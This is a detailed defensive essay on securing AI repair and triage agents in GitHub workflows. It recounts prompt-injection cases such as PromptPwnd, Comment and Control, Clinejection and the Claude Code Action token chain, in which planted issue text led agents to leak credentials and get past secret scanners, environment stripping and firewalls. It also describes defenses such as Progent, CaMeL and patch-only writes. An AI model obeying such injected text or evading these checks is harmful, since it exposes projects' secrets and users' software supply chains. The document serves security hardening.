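Google rated the advisory 10.0, the maximum severity. Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, an entry in the security firm's database, links it to CVE-2026-12537, but that number refers to a different flaw from the process gap. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the program that launches the container. A malicious settings file in the workspace could run code on the host before the sandbox started.

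In version 0.39.1, Google made Gemini CLI apply command lists in the automatic mode and stop trusting folders unless the operator says so. The advisory warns that some existing workflows may fail silently. It doesn't describe a fix for the process gap, though Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. Google tells projects that handle untrusted input to follow its hardening guidance and then set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. A project that sets the variable just to get its workflow running again brings back much of the original risk.

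#### The workspace two Codex passes shared

OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace. The first pass could write an `AGENTS.md` file, and the second pass, which had more privileges, loaded that file as trusted guidance. An attacker who redirected the first pass could therefore give instructions to the second. Codex's sandbox protects certain paths, but such protection helps only if the designers anticipated which files a later pass would trust.

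OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and, according to Underhill, documented `AGENTS.md` as an untrusted input. The new workflow protects OpenAI's own repository, but other projects that run several passes in one workspace have to separate the passes themselves. Underhill reports that the researchers warned such projects may still be vulnerable.

A repair system can easily have the same weakness if it uses one agent to reproduce a fault, another to write the patch and a third to review it, all in one directory. The first agent can leave files there that influence the others. It would be safer to start each stage from a fresh copy of the main branch and pass it only the data it needs.

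As a general rule, Meged recommends checking trust again wherever a later component uses a result. For example, if a harness has labelled a command "read-only", the component that posts the command's output in public should not rely on that label.

### Progent and rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic way to make these decisions outside the model, using a small language for writing policies about tool calls. A rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. Ordinary code checks every call against the policy before the tool runs. If the policy forbids a call, the system can stop the run, ask the user or tell the model about the refusal so that it can try something else.

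For the date library, a policy might contain three rules:

1. Allow the editor if the path is `leap.py`.
2. Allow the test runner if the argument is the name of an existing leap-year test.
3. Forbid every other call.

If text in an issue leads the model to try to edit the workflow file, the model calls the editor with that file's path. Rule 1 doesn't match, and rule 3 blocks the call. The agent receives a refusal and can continue with the repair. If the text instead leads the model to put harmful code in `leap.py`, rule 1 allows the call.

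Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks such as handling email and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the data. In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. A revision later that year reported 0%. These are strong results, but the benchmark has a fixed set of attacker goals, so a policy that forbids all of them scores perfectly even if it would allow other attacks. The tasks also differ from code repair, in which an agent often can't know at the start which files it will need.

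Progent can have a language model generate a policy from the user's request and update it as the agent works. This saves a lot of effort, and Shi and colleagues report that it withstood attacks on the generation step. But it makes security depend on a model's decisions again, and any update based on what the agent has read could let injected text influence the rules. A repair agent does much the same job on every run, so its maintainers can reasonably write the policy once by hand.

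Progent's main practical advantage is that developers can add it to an existing agent with few changes. But its rules can still have the problems described earlier. A rule that permits a shell command by matching its text is no safer than the filters that Trail of Bits bypassed.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

A policy that checks only a call's arguments can't always distinguish safe calls from unsafe ones. In GitLost, for instance, the agent's comment contained the text of a private README, but nothing in the text marked it as private. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records where each piece of data came from.

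1. A privileged model reads the operator's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. It doesn't see the data that those tools return.
2. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value in a format that the program specifies.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value, recording its sources and who may read it.
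4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy.

When the program combines two values x and y into z, the interpreter combines their labels:

- sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If x is a private README that only employees may read and y is public text, then only employees may read z. The interpreter would block posting z in a public comment, as GitHub's secrecy tags would if GitHub enforced them. The attack would probably fail earlier, because the privileged model would not have read the hostile issue and so would have no reason to fetch the private README.

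Debenedetti and colleagues also tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they reported that it completed 67% of the tasks with provable security. In the June revision, the figure was 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The security guarantee requires correct policies and an interpreter that works as designed, but doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system, and the researchers acknowledge that some information can still leak through side channels, such as how many times a program repeats a step. The Hugging Face download counter shows how an apparently harmless side effect can carry data.

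CaMeL is harder to apply to code repair than to office work. The privileged model has to plan before it sees any data, whereas someone debugging a program usually decides what to look at next from what they have just read. A repair version could have a fixed plan to extract the failing date, reproduce the crash, have the quarantined model write a patch and submit the result. The patch would carry an untrusted label because the model that wrote it had read a stranger's report. The interpreter could restrict the patch to `leap.py` or a review queue, but it could not determine whether the patch was good.

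*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a complete plan, including branches for different situations, before the agent sees anything an attacker could control. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Injected text could not add a step to the plan, but an attacker could change what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into a branch meant for another situation. An attacker could do the same to a repair agent through a bug report. For example, if the plan includes reverting the latest change whenever a report links it to a crash, and that change is a security fix, anyone could get the fix removed by filing a false report.

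## Keeping credentials and privileged jobs out of reach

Rules on tool calls work only while the attacker has to act through the agent. If a hijacked agent reads a token and copies it into a public comment, the attacker can send requests to GitHub from their own computer, where no harness checks the commands. GitHub will accept the requests because this kind of token works for whoever holds it.

Let K be the set of credentials that the agent can both read and pass to an outsider, and let P(k) be everything that credential k permits. Then

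R(C) ⊇ P(k) for every k in K.

One leaked credential can therefore make R(C), the set of effects a hijacked agent can cause, far larger than its tools alone would allow. Suppose the date library's agent has only the two tools described earlier, which read `crash.txt` and edit `leap.py`. If the crash script also writes the runner's environment variables, including the workflow token, to `crash.txt`, as debugging scripts sometimes do, the agent can copy the token into its patch. The attacker could then use the token to change any file it covers while it remains valid.

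A project like the date library has several credentials worth stealing. Anyone holding the model's API key can run up charges on the project's account. The workflow token gives access to the repository. The release job uses a publishing token to upload new versions to the registry that other programmers download from. A repair agent needs to call a model and read the repository, but it doesn't need to see any of these credentials.

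### GitHub's isolation, part by part

GitHub set out to give the agents in its Agentic Workflows no access to secrets. It splits the runner into several containers and keeps the credentials in ones the agent can't enter.

The agent runs its shell commands, builds and tests in its own container. The operating system's kernel separates this container from the others, so a malicious test can't read another container's memory or environment variables. This separation suits a repair agent much better than a list of permitted commands, because it holds even when the agent runs arbitrary code. But it depends on the kernel and the container software working correctly, which GitHub's threat model assumes.

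A private network connects the agent's container to a firewall, which allows internet traffic only to listed destinations. This prevents a hijacked agent from uploading data to an arbitrary server. However, a build fails if it tries to download a package from an unlisted site. A maintainer can add the site, but each addition is another place where data might go, as Hugging Face was in Novee's tests.

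The agent's requests to its model provider require an API key. A separate proxy holds the key and forwards the requests. A hijacked agent can still waste money by sending requests during its run, but it can't steal the key for later use. The proxy barely reduces the agent's usefulness, provided that it supports the project's chosen provider.

The gateway that applies the integrity filter also holds the credentials for the agent's other tools, and no other component has access to them. It starts each tool server in an isolated container. When the agent asks for an issue, for example, the gateway arranges the request without revealing the token. Tools that expect a token in the agent's own environment need adapting.

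Hiding a token does not reduce what it permits. In GitLost, which Levi demonstrated on this same system, the agent disclosed a private README without stealing any credential, because it could ask the gateway for the file. The gateway, like Hardy's compiler, used its own authority on a stranger's behalf. Maintainers therefore still have to choose a token that covers only the repositories the agent needs.

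Last, GitHub restricts the agent's view of the runner's files. It confines the agent to a read-only view of the runner's whole file system, with selected directories covered by empty ones. The compilers and other tools that a repair needs are usually on the runner already, so the agent can use them without being able to tamper with them. Installing them again inside the container would duplicate work and require adding more download sites to the firewall's list.

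Read-only access is the most useful compromise in the design and probably the easiest to get wrong, because the agent can still read files it can't change. A secret stays hidden only if somebody has hidden its directory from the agent, so a setup step that saves a password in an unexpected place could expose it. The step that copies the repository onto the runner can also leave the workflow token in the copy's settings, unless the project turns this off.

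Some useful tests also become impossible. If a test has to log in to a real database, the password must be available to the code under test, and a hijacked agent can change that code. The project can give the test a throwaway database with nothing valuable in it, or wait until someone has reviewed the patch before running the test with the real password. The date library doesn't have this problem because calculating leap years requires no password.

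The firewall logs destinations, the proxy logs model requests, and the gateway logs tool calls. These logs help maintainers reconstruct an attack but don't prevent one. GitHub's documentation excludes side channels and covert channels from the threat model, so the design isn't guaranteed to stop leaks through channels such as the timing of permitted requests.

### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

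Many projects run agents in ordinary workflows without these partitions. The security firm Aikido described the resulting weakness in December 2025 and named it PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* explains that the affected workflows put text from issues, pull requests or commits into a model's prompt and gave the model both powerful credentials and tools that could publish text. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had such workflows but doesn't explain how it counted them.

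Aikido's main example was the workflow that sorted issues for Google's own Gemini CLI project. The agent could use only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but its environment also contained a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access. Aikido planted an issue that led the agent to put secrets into the issue's public text. The researchers tested this on a private copy with dummy credentials, so they did not take any real Google secrets.

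In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published a set of related attacks called Comment and Control. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan's post, preserved in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), explains that the name is a play on "command and control", the term for the servers from which attackers direct hijacked machines. These attacks needed no such server, because the attacker sent the instructions and received the stolen credentials through GitHub.

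| Agent | Its job | Credentials exposed | Output that carried them | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI in Google's own project (PromptPwnd) | Sorting issues | Gemini API key and GitHub token, with a Google Cloud token also in reach | The issue's text | Google fixed the workflow within four days |
| Claude Code Security Review | Reviewing pull requests | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | A review comment and the workflow's log | Anthropic blocked one command and added security advice to its documentation |
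| Gemini CLI Action | Handling issues | Gemini API key | A public comment | Google paid a bounty, but Guan describes no fix |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Fixing issues | GitHub tokens, including a personal access token, and a Copilot API token | A file in a pull request | GitHub paid a bounty and said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Copilot case is the most relevant here because that agent takes an issue and produces a code change. It also had the strongest defences. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, scanned its commits for secrets and limited its network connections, but Guan got past all three.

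The first defence removed the variables from the shell but not from the parent process or the tool server, and a command run in the shell could inspect both. The secret scanner looked for the usual patterns of GitHub tokens, so it missed the tokens once the agent had encoded them. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub because the agent submits its work there, so the encoded credentials got out in a normal pull request. The instructions were hidden in an HTML comment, so the person who assigned the issue to Copilot would have seen only an innocent request.

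GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue. It reopened the report after he showed that Copilot's code contained a filter meant to prevent this kind of theft, then called the exposure an existing "architectural limitation". Anthropic rated the flaw in its review tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity and said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic's fix blocked a command that lists running processes, but Guan notes that other commands can obtain the same data.

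The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so maintainers still running an older version would have had little reason to update.

We can't tell from these demonstrations how many projects an outsider could steal credentials from. GitHub's default limits on pull requests from forks block some of these attacks, and Claude Code and Codex normally require the person who starts them to have write access. Daelman notes that a project using Codex is vulnerable only if it changes two safe settings. But Aikido found that when a project used Claude Code with risky settings, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token.

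### Secrets left in the next process

Anthropic's sandbox should have prevented some of these thefts. In workflows that outsiders could start, Claude Code's shell ran under Bubblewrap, a Linux program that isolates processes, and received an environment with the secrets removed. Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in Claude Code's main process, and could read that process's environment, which still contained the Anthropic API key.

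In Microsoft's laboratory test, the injected text presented the task as a compliance review and had the model alter the key before printing it. Neither the model's refusal training nor GitHub's secret scanner stopped the altered key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and six days later Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which prevents the tool from reading several sensitive system files.

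Novee found a similar gap between parent and child processes in Gemini CLI. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations like the ones it attacked. In all these products, the designers had removed the secrets from one process's environment but left them in another process that the agent could inspect. If the key is moved to a separate container, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, designers don't have to anticipate every tool that could be used to find it.

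Secret scanners are still worth having because they catch accidental leaks, but they can't stop a hijacked agent from leaking a token. The agent can rewrite the token in any number of ways that let the attacker recover it, and a scanner has to recognise the one the agent uses.

Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", which forbids a workflow from combining all three parts of the lethal trifecta: exposure to untrusted content, access to secrets, and the ability to communicate externally, which Microsoft broadens to include the ability to change things. A repair agent on a public project needs to read strangers' code and reports and submit a patch, so under this rule it can't have access to secrets.

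A project can also limit the damage if a credential leaks. Microsoft suggests using a separate key for each workflow and environment, so that a stolen key gives access to less, and setting alerts for unusual use. Aikido suggests restricting GitHub tokens to known network addresses, so that a stolen token doesn't work from the thief's own computer.

### How a triage job could reach Cline's releases

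Even an agent with no valuable credentials can be dangerous if it can leave something for a more privileged job to use. Cline, a coding tool with about five million installations, had this problem in its own repository. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. The agent did not repair code, but like most repair agents it could run shell commands.

According to Cline's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the triage agent by opening an issue. The agent's workflow token could read the code and edit issues but not push changes. The publishing tokens were in a different workflow, which released a test version every night. Someone checking only the triage job's permissions would have concluded that it couldn't affect a release.

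The two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs run faster. Any workflow on the repository's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if its definition includes no caching step. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when the cache gets too big. An attacker who controlled the triage job could therefore fill the cache until GitHub deleted the real packages, then save altered ones in their place. The nightly job would then load the altered packages and run the attacker's code in the same job as the publishing tokens.

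Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, describes it in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan. He tested the injection in a mirror of the repository, using his own API key, and the agent ran his code in every attempt. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the prize competition described earlier. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, and the competition had a stricter test of success, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to rely on a model's low average attack success rate to protect a particular workflow.

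Separating test versions from real releases did not help either. Two of the marketplaces Cline used tie a publishing token to the publisher, so the token for the nightly test extension could also release the main one. On npm, the JavaScript package registry, Cline published both versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the maintainers believed they had finished. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

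On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The new version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines, but was otherwise unchanged. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

The chain from an issue to the stolen token is plausible, but neither account proves it. Khan found failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of his own published tool for tampering with caches. He considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says he can't be sure. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have followed that route, but doesn't identify the issue that started it. The token was certainly used, which shows how little other controls matter once a credential is stolen. Cline told Khan that its production releases required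 a maintainer's approval, but the person with the token could bypass the release workflow.

Cline no longer uses caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and its npm releases no longer depend on a stored token. The release workflow proves its identity to npm for each release, and each version carries a signed record of the source commit and workflow run that produced it. The maintainers test revoked credentials to make sure they have stopped working. Khan recommended publishing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that someone who compromised the nightly job could not publish an official release.

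### The Claude Code Action token chain

A job can also turn a weak credential into a stronger one. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how this could happen in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running Claude in GitHub workflows. The component can triage issues, review code or write changes on request.

By default, the component refused to start for anyone without write access, but it made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts. Anyone can create an app, and the app can open an issue in a public repository even if the project's administrators have never installed it. The designers apparently assumed that administrators would have approved any app that triggered the component. Only one of the component's two modes also checked for a human user, so in the other mode an outsider could use an app to start a workflow intended for trusted people.

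The more serious problem came after the agent started. Claude Code Action obtained its powers in three steps:

1. The workflow asked GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which workflow was running and in which repository.
2. It sent this statement to Anthropic's server.
3. The server checked the signature and returned a token for the Claude GitHub App, which could change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

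The credentials for the first step of the exchange were in the process's environment. RyotaK got the agent to copy them into an issue, and he could then carry out the whole exchange himself. The default workflow file gave its own token only read access to the code, but it also included permission to request an identity token. That permission looks harmless on a list, but it led to write access through Anthropic's server.

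Anthropic used a similar workflow in the repository that holds Claude Code Action. An attacker could have changed Claude Code Action there, and the change would have spread to projects that depended on it. RyotaK demonstrated the attack with a test commit and does not report that anybody used it against Anthropic. But he says attackers exploited variants of a related misconfiguration elsewhere.

Anthropic's example triage workflow, which many projects had copied, was misconfigured. It let anyone start the agent and gave the job permission to edit issues. The agent's closing summary appeared on a public page, so injected text could make the agent reveal the job's token there. An attacker couldn't use the token to change the code, but could use it to edit an issue that a maintainer had written.

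If a maintainer then opened an issue asking Claude to fix something, the attacker could use the stolen token to edit the request before the second workflow read it. That workflow would confirm that the maintainer's account had write access, then follow the attacker's instructions with its more powerful credentials. Giving the two jobs separate tokens would not prevent this, because the stolen token could edit the text that the second job followed.

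Anthropic fixed the exception for apps four days after RyotaK reported it in January 2026. Fixing the related problems took several more rounds, from February to April. Anthropic switched off the public summary by default, removed secrets from child processes and made the component ignore text edited after the event that started the run.

This last rule works only if an attacker can't change which event counts as the start. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports such a flaw. A collaborator who could organise issues but not write code could wait for a maintainer to authorise a run, then move the cut-off later and add text after the authorisation. It would be safer to save a copy of the text the maintainer approved and give the agent only that copy.

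RyotaK says he has reported around 50 flaws that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. He advises against letting users without write access start Claude Code Action, even in a job with few permissions. On a public project, a maintainer would then have to start each repair.

### Checking the date library

Maintainers can look for these connections before they switch on an agent. For each job j, let W(j) be the set of stores that j can write to if an attacker controls it, and let D(j) be the set of stores that j reads. A store here is anything that keeps data between jobs. Draw an arrow from job j to job k whenever

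W(j) ∩ D(k) ≠ ∅.

An attacker may be able to get from the repair job to the release job through other jobs, so comparing only those two isn't enough. In RyotaK's example, the triage job could write to an issue that a more powerful job later read.

To check credentials, the maintainers should list what each job can obtain with its tokens, including any stronger tokens it can exchange them for, and add the results to W(j).

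Suppose the date library has a repair job and a release job in the same repository, with the convenient setup described at the start. Both jobs can access the following stores, each listed with the change that would remove the unwanted link between the jobs.

| Shared store | How the repair job could affect a release | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Package cache | The release job loads altered packages | Don't use a cache in the release job |
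| Runner's disk | Files or running programs remain after a repair | Give each job a new virtual machine |
| Build files passed between jobs | The release includes a program that the repair job built | Have the release job build from the main branch |
| Tokens and stored secrets | The repair job takes a publishing token or exchanges its identity token for a stronger one | Give publishing secrets only to the release job, and don't let the repair job request identity tokens |
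| Issues, comments and release notes | The release job treats edited text as an instruction | Keep this text out of the release job's commands and prompts |
| Version tags | A tag moves to the attacker's code | Keep tag permissions away from the repair job, and identify the code to release by its full commit hash |
| Package registry | A token for test versions also publishes real ones | Use a separate package name and token for test versions |
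| Main branch and workflow files | The repair job changes the library or the release process directly | Remove write access, and accept changes only through reviewed pull requests |

Workflows often use version tags to load components written by other people, but a tag can later be moved to different code. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) describes an attack on a component called issues-helper. Attackers moved all its tags to malicious code that read credentials from the runner's memory. The attack did not involve an AI agent, but any job that loaded the component by its tag would have run the code. Workflows that specified the full commit hash of a known good version were safe, so the date library's release job should use such hashes for every outside component it loads.

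Most of these changes are only a minor inconvenience for the date library's maintainers. Without a cache, the release job has to download packages again, which takes a few more minutes. GitHub's own runners normally use new virtual machines already, but a project that uses its own computers has to set them up itself. Separating test versions from real releases is more awkward because users have to install a package with a different name.

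The maintainers can't completely cut the link through the main branch, because a repair is useful only if it reaches a release. But they can make the proposed patch the only output that leaves the repair job, and have someone other than the agent decide whether to merge it.

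## Letting the agent write only a patch

A repair agent usually delivers its work by pushing it to a branch (a separate line of changes) and opening a pull request. But the token it uses to push can write to the whole repository, not just the files involved in the fault.

Patch-only write access avoids this by dividing the work between two jobs. For the date library, they would run as follows.

1. The agent's job has read-only permissions. The agent edits and tests its own copy of the code. When it finishes, the job saves a patch (a file listing the lines to add and remove, also called a diff) with a title and description for the pull request.
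2. The submission job starts after the agent has stopped. It can push a branch and open a pull request, but it contains no model that can choose what to do. Ordinary code checks the patch and submits it if it passes.

The submission job still needs a powerful credential, which on GitHub means write access to the code and to pull requests. An attacker who found a flaw in the job's checks might be able to misuse these permissions, which the agent no longer has. But maintainers can test the checks on sample patches and expect the same result every time, which they can't expect from a model.

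If the agent holds a push token, a hijacked agent can do everything the token permits. With patch-only access, the only write it can make directly is to open a pull request containing a patch that passes the checks. It can still indirectly cause whatever CI and other machines do with that patch, and those effects can be extensive.

### GitHub's staged outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows splits every write in this way, not only patches. The agent requests a write through a tool, and a separate job performs it later. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the rules. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) The specification is a working draft that GitHub revises often, and this section describes the rules as of 1 October 2026.

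The maintainers first declare which types of write the agent may request. GitHub defines more than 40, from opening an issue to editing a release, but the date library needs only the one that creates a pull request. If the maintainers declared none, GitHub would by default let the agent open one issue per run, which is enough to publish anything the agent has read. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* also recommends a strict mode, which rejects any workflow that gives the agent's own job write permissions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that staging a write doesn't guarantee that a person will review it, because some types can publish text or merge pull requests automatically.

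GitHub limits how many requests of each type the agent can make per run. By default, the agent can request one pull request. If it asks for two, GitHub rejects both to avoid carrying out half of a plan. Because the limit applies to each run separately, an attacker who files 100 issues could still get 100 pull requests if every new issue starts a run. GitHub checks the limits while the agent is working, so that the agent can correct an accidental violation, and again in the submission job, in case someone has tampered with the saved requests.

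The submission job also cleans the text of each request. It removes invisible characters and HTML comments, which could hide instructions for another agent. It disables commands at the start of a text and mentions of unapproved accounts, since either might trigger another bot. If the maintainers have listed permitted websites, it removes links to any others. These rules cover fields such as titles and descriptions, but not comments in the patch's code.

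Before the submission job starts, a separate detection job looks for threats. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a model receives the workflow's instructions, the agent's requests and the patch, and gives a yes or no for each of three threats: a prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious code change. If any answer is yes, or if the detection fails, the submission job does not run.

If the request gets through, the submission job builds its call to GitHub from the fields defined for that type of request and discards any others the agent added. When it pushes to an existing pull request, it measures the patch's size and ignores any size the agent reports. It also checks the destination, which by default must be the workflow's own repository. It opens the pull request only after these steps, and makes it a draft unless the maintainers choose otherwise.

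On 29 September 2026, GitHub added a rule that workflows able to process private data must by default restrict what they write to public places. The rule addresses the kind of leak seen in GitLost, but GitHub has not published a test of the rule against that attack.

### What the detection model adds

The detection job is the only step in this sequence that depends on a model. GitHub describes the other steps, which filter requests, moderate content and remove secrets, as deterministic analysis. A deterministic check can have bugs, but it doesn't follow instructions in the text it examines. The detection model might, and the attacker may have dictated the patch and description it reads.

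Let H be the event that an attack hijacks the agent and M the event that the detector misses it. The chance that both happen is

P(H and M) = P(H) × P(M | H).

If the two models failed independently, P(M | H) would equal the detector's ordinary miss rate. That assumption seems too optimistic, because GitHub uses the same AI engine for both jobs by default, and text that fooled the agent is more likely than average to fool a similar model. Choosing a different engine should help, but in the prize competition described earlier, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. GitHub's guide gives no detection rate.

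The detector is still worth having. If its job has no write access, a hijacked detector can do little more than pass a bad patch on to the remaining checks or block a good one. But maintainers might loosen the other checks because they trust the detector.

Projects can add ordinary scanners to the detection job or use them instead of the model. They also need to test the code that interprets a model's answer. An example in GitHub's guide uses Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe". The example approves any reply containing the letters "safe", which also appear in "unsafe", so it would let through a patch that the model had correctly flagged.

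GitHub also defines a warn mode, in which a detected threat does not always stop a write. If the detector flags a new pull request, the submission job opens it anyway, with a prominent caution and a label. It turns a flagged push to an existing pull request into a new pull request, and it drops flagged requests to merge. If the detector crashes, the job still opens a new pull request, but with a different warning. Warn mode lets a maintainer decide whether an alarm is false, but it also puts the flagged code on a branch where CI may run it.

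### Checking a patch, with two examples

Suppose the date library's agent may now edit any Python file in the source directory, `src/`. The maintainers want some files to stay off limits even if they later widen that permission.

| Protected file | What a hostile change could do |
|---|---|
| Workflow definitions | Run other commands in CI or give a job more permissions |
| Dependency manifests, which list the packages a project needs | Make the build download and run another package |
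| Instruction files | Redirect later runs of the agent |
| Ownership rules, which name the required reviewers for each file | Remove a reviewer |
| Tests | Delete the test that would have exposed a bad change |

The submission job could run this check:

```text
ALLOWED   = Python files in src/
PROTECTED = workflow definitions, dependency manifests,
            instruction files, ownership rules, tests

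check(patch):
    files = every file the patch adds, edits, renames or deletes
    if there are more than 5 files or 200 changed lines: refuse
    for each file in files:
        if it is a link, a binary or an executable: refuse
        for each path it has before or after the change:
            if the path leads outside the repository: refuse
            if the path is in PROTECTED: refuse
            if the path is not in ALLOWED: refuse
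    apply the patch to a fresh copy of the main branch
    if that fails, or changes a file not in files: refuse
    accept
```

The crash on 29 February happens because the library adds a year to the date and gets a day that doesn't exist. The agent's first patch moves the result to 1 March:

```diff
--- a/src/leap.py
+++ b/src/leap.py
@@ -12,2 +12,4 @@
 def add_year(d):
+    if d.month == 2 and d.day == 29:
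+        return date(d.year + 1, 3, 1)
     return date(d.year + 1, d.month, d.day)
```

The patch adds two lines to a single file. The job accepts it because the file's path is in `src/` and is not protected, and the patch applies without changing anything else.

Another patch contains the same fix, but also changes the workflow that runs the tests:

```diff
--- a/.github/workflows/test.yml
+++ b/.github/workflows/test.yml
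@@ -8,2 +8,2 @@
 permissions:
-  contents: read
+  contents: write
```

This patch is also small, and its change to `src/leap.py` passes. But the other file it changes is a workflow definition, so the job rejects the whole patch. The same rule applies whether the agent was hijacked or made the change just because the tests seemed to need more access.

GitHub's own limits for a new pull request are much looser. *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives defaults of 100 files and 1,024 KB. The specification gives a default of 10 KB for a push to an existing pull request. GitHub's protected files include package manifests, instruction files and security configuration, but not tests, so a project that wants to protect its tests should leave them out of its separate list of allowed files.

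The checking code has to interpret file names exactly as Git does. For example, Git can write an unusual name in an encoded form, so GitHub requires the checker to decode names before comparing them. GitHub also requires it to check protected files both in the patch and after applying it.

The checker also shouldn't trust anything the agent could have altered. In September 2026, GitHub added a threat of this kind to its specification. The program that prepares a patch may search the agent's working directory for the right repository, and a hijacked agent could plant a fake repository there. Settings in the fake might make Git start another program in a process that holds a GitHub token. GitHub now requires the program that prepares the patch to consult a list produced by the workflow's compiler, to search only if the list has no usable entry, and to use only Git commands that read settings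 without running anything. The specification is unclear about how much an attacker could gain, because its architecture diagram shows this program without access to GitHub's API.

None of these checks determines whether the code in `src/leap.py` is correct or secure.

### Running a patch before anyone merges it

An accepted patch still runs as code when CI tests the pull request. Let Run(p) be everything that could happen when CI runs patch p. If CI runs every patch that passes the checks, then

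R(C) ⊇ Run(p) for every p in V.

The path check limits where an attacker can put code, but the CI machine's permissions determine what the code can do.

On GitHub, those permissions depend partly on where the branch is. Workflows triggered by a stranger's pull request from a fork normally run without secrets or write access, but workflows on a branch in the project's own repository can have both. If an agent writes code at a stranger's suggestion and pushes it to such a branch, the code can get privileges it would not have had if the stranger had submitted it directly.

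Adnan Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a flaw that let outsiders steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Khan reported it on 21 May 2025, two days after GitHub released a preview of the agent. Copilot pushed its changes to a branch in the project's own repository and could also add or change workflow files. GitHub recognised the risk and held back any workflow run that Copilot triggered until someone with write access approved it.

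The approval rule did not cover runs that other people triggered. Once Copilot had put a hostile workflow on its branch, an outsider could open a pull request against that branch. The workflow then ran with access to the project's secrets, although nobody had approved or merged it.

The attack began with an issue that a maintainer had to assign to Copilot. Even a maintainer who read the issue carefully could miss the attack, because the attacker could edit the text after the maintainer assigned the issue but before Copilot read it, then change it back.

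GitHub stopped such pull requests from triggering the workflow within two days of Khan's report, and in July it closed the gap between assignment and reading. Since December 2025, the event he used has always run the workflow file from the default branch, so a file on an unmerged branch no longer affects those runs. Khan had also reported another route, which he has not published and which still worked when he tested it on 2 December 2025.

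Khan contrasts Copilot with Dependabot, GitHub's older tool for updating dependencies. Dependabot's pull requests run with a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, whereas Copilot's runs had full privileges and relied on a person's approval. Dependabot's arrangement is safer because it still protects the project's main secrets when a reviewer makes a mistake.

GitHub still requires someone to approve workflow runs on Copilot's changes by default, by clicking "Approve and run workflows" on the pull request. GitHub advises them to check for changes to workflow files first. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn this requirement off. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval delays test results. GitHub's *configuring agent settings* warns that without approval, unreviewed code may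 gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Maintainers can get early test results and still decide whether to approve the patch. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), before Copilot asks for a person's review, it runs the project's tests, several security scanners and an AI code review, and tries to fix any problems they find. These checks help the agent improve its patch, but the results are less reliable if the agent has been hijacked, because it could alter a test before running it.

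Khan predicted that developers would tire of approving runs and automate the approvals. In August 2026, GitHub added an experimental staged output that lets an agent request approval for a waiting run. Maintainers must list the workflows the agent may approve and supply a separate token. The run must belong to the pull request that started the agent or to one the maintainers have listed, and the pull request must not change a protected file. These rules would block an altered workflow file, but they don't cover what `src/leap.py` does when it runs. A project should therefore list only workflows that it would be willing to run on a stranger's code.

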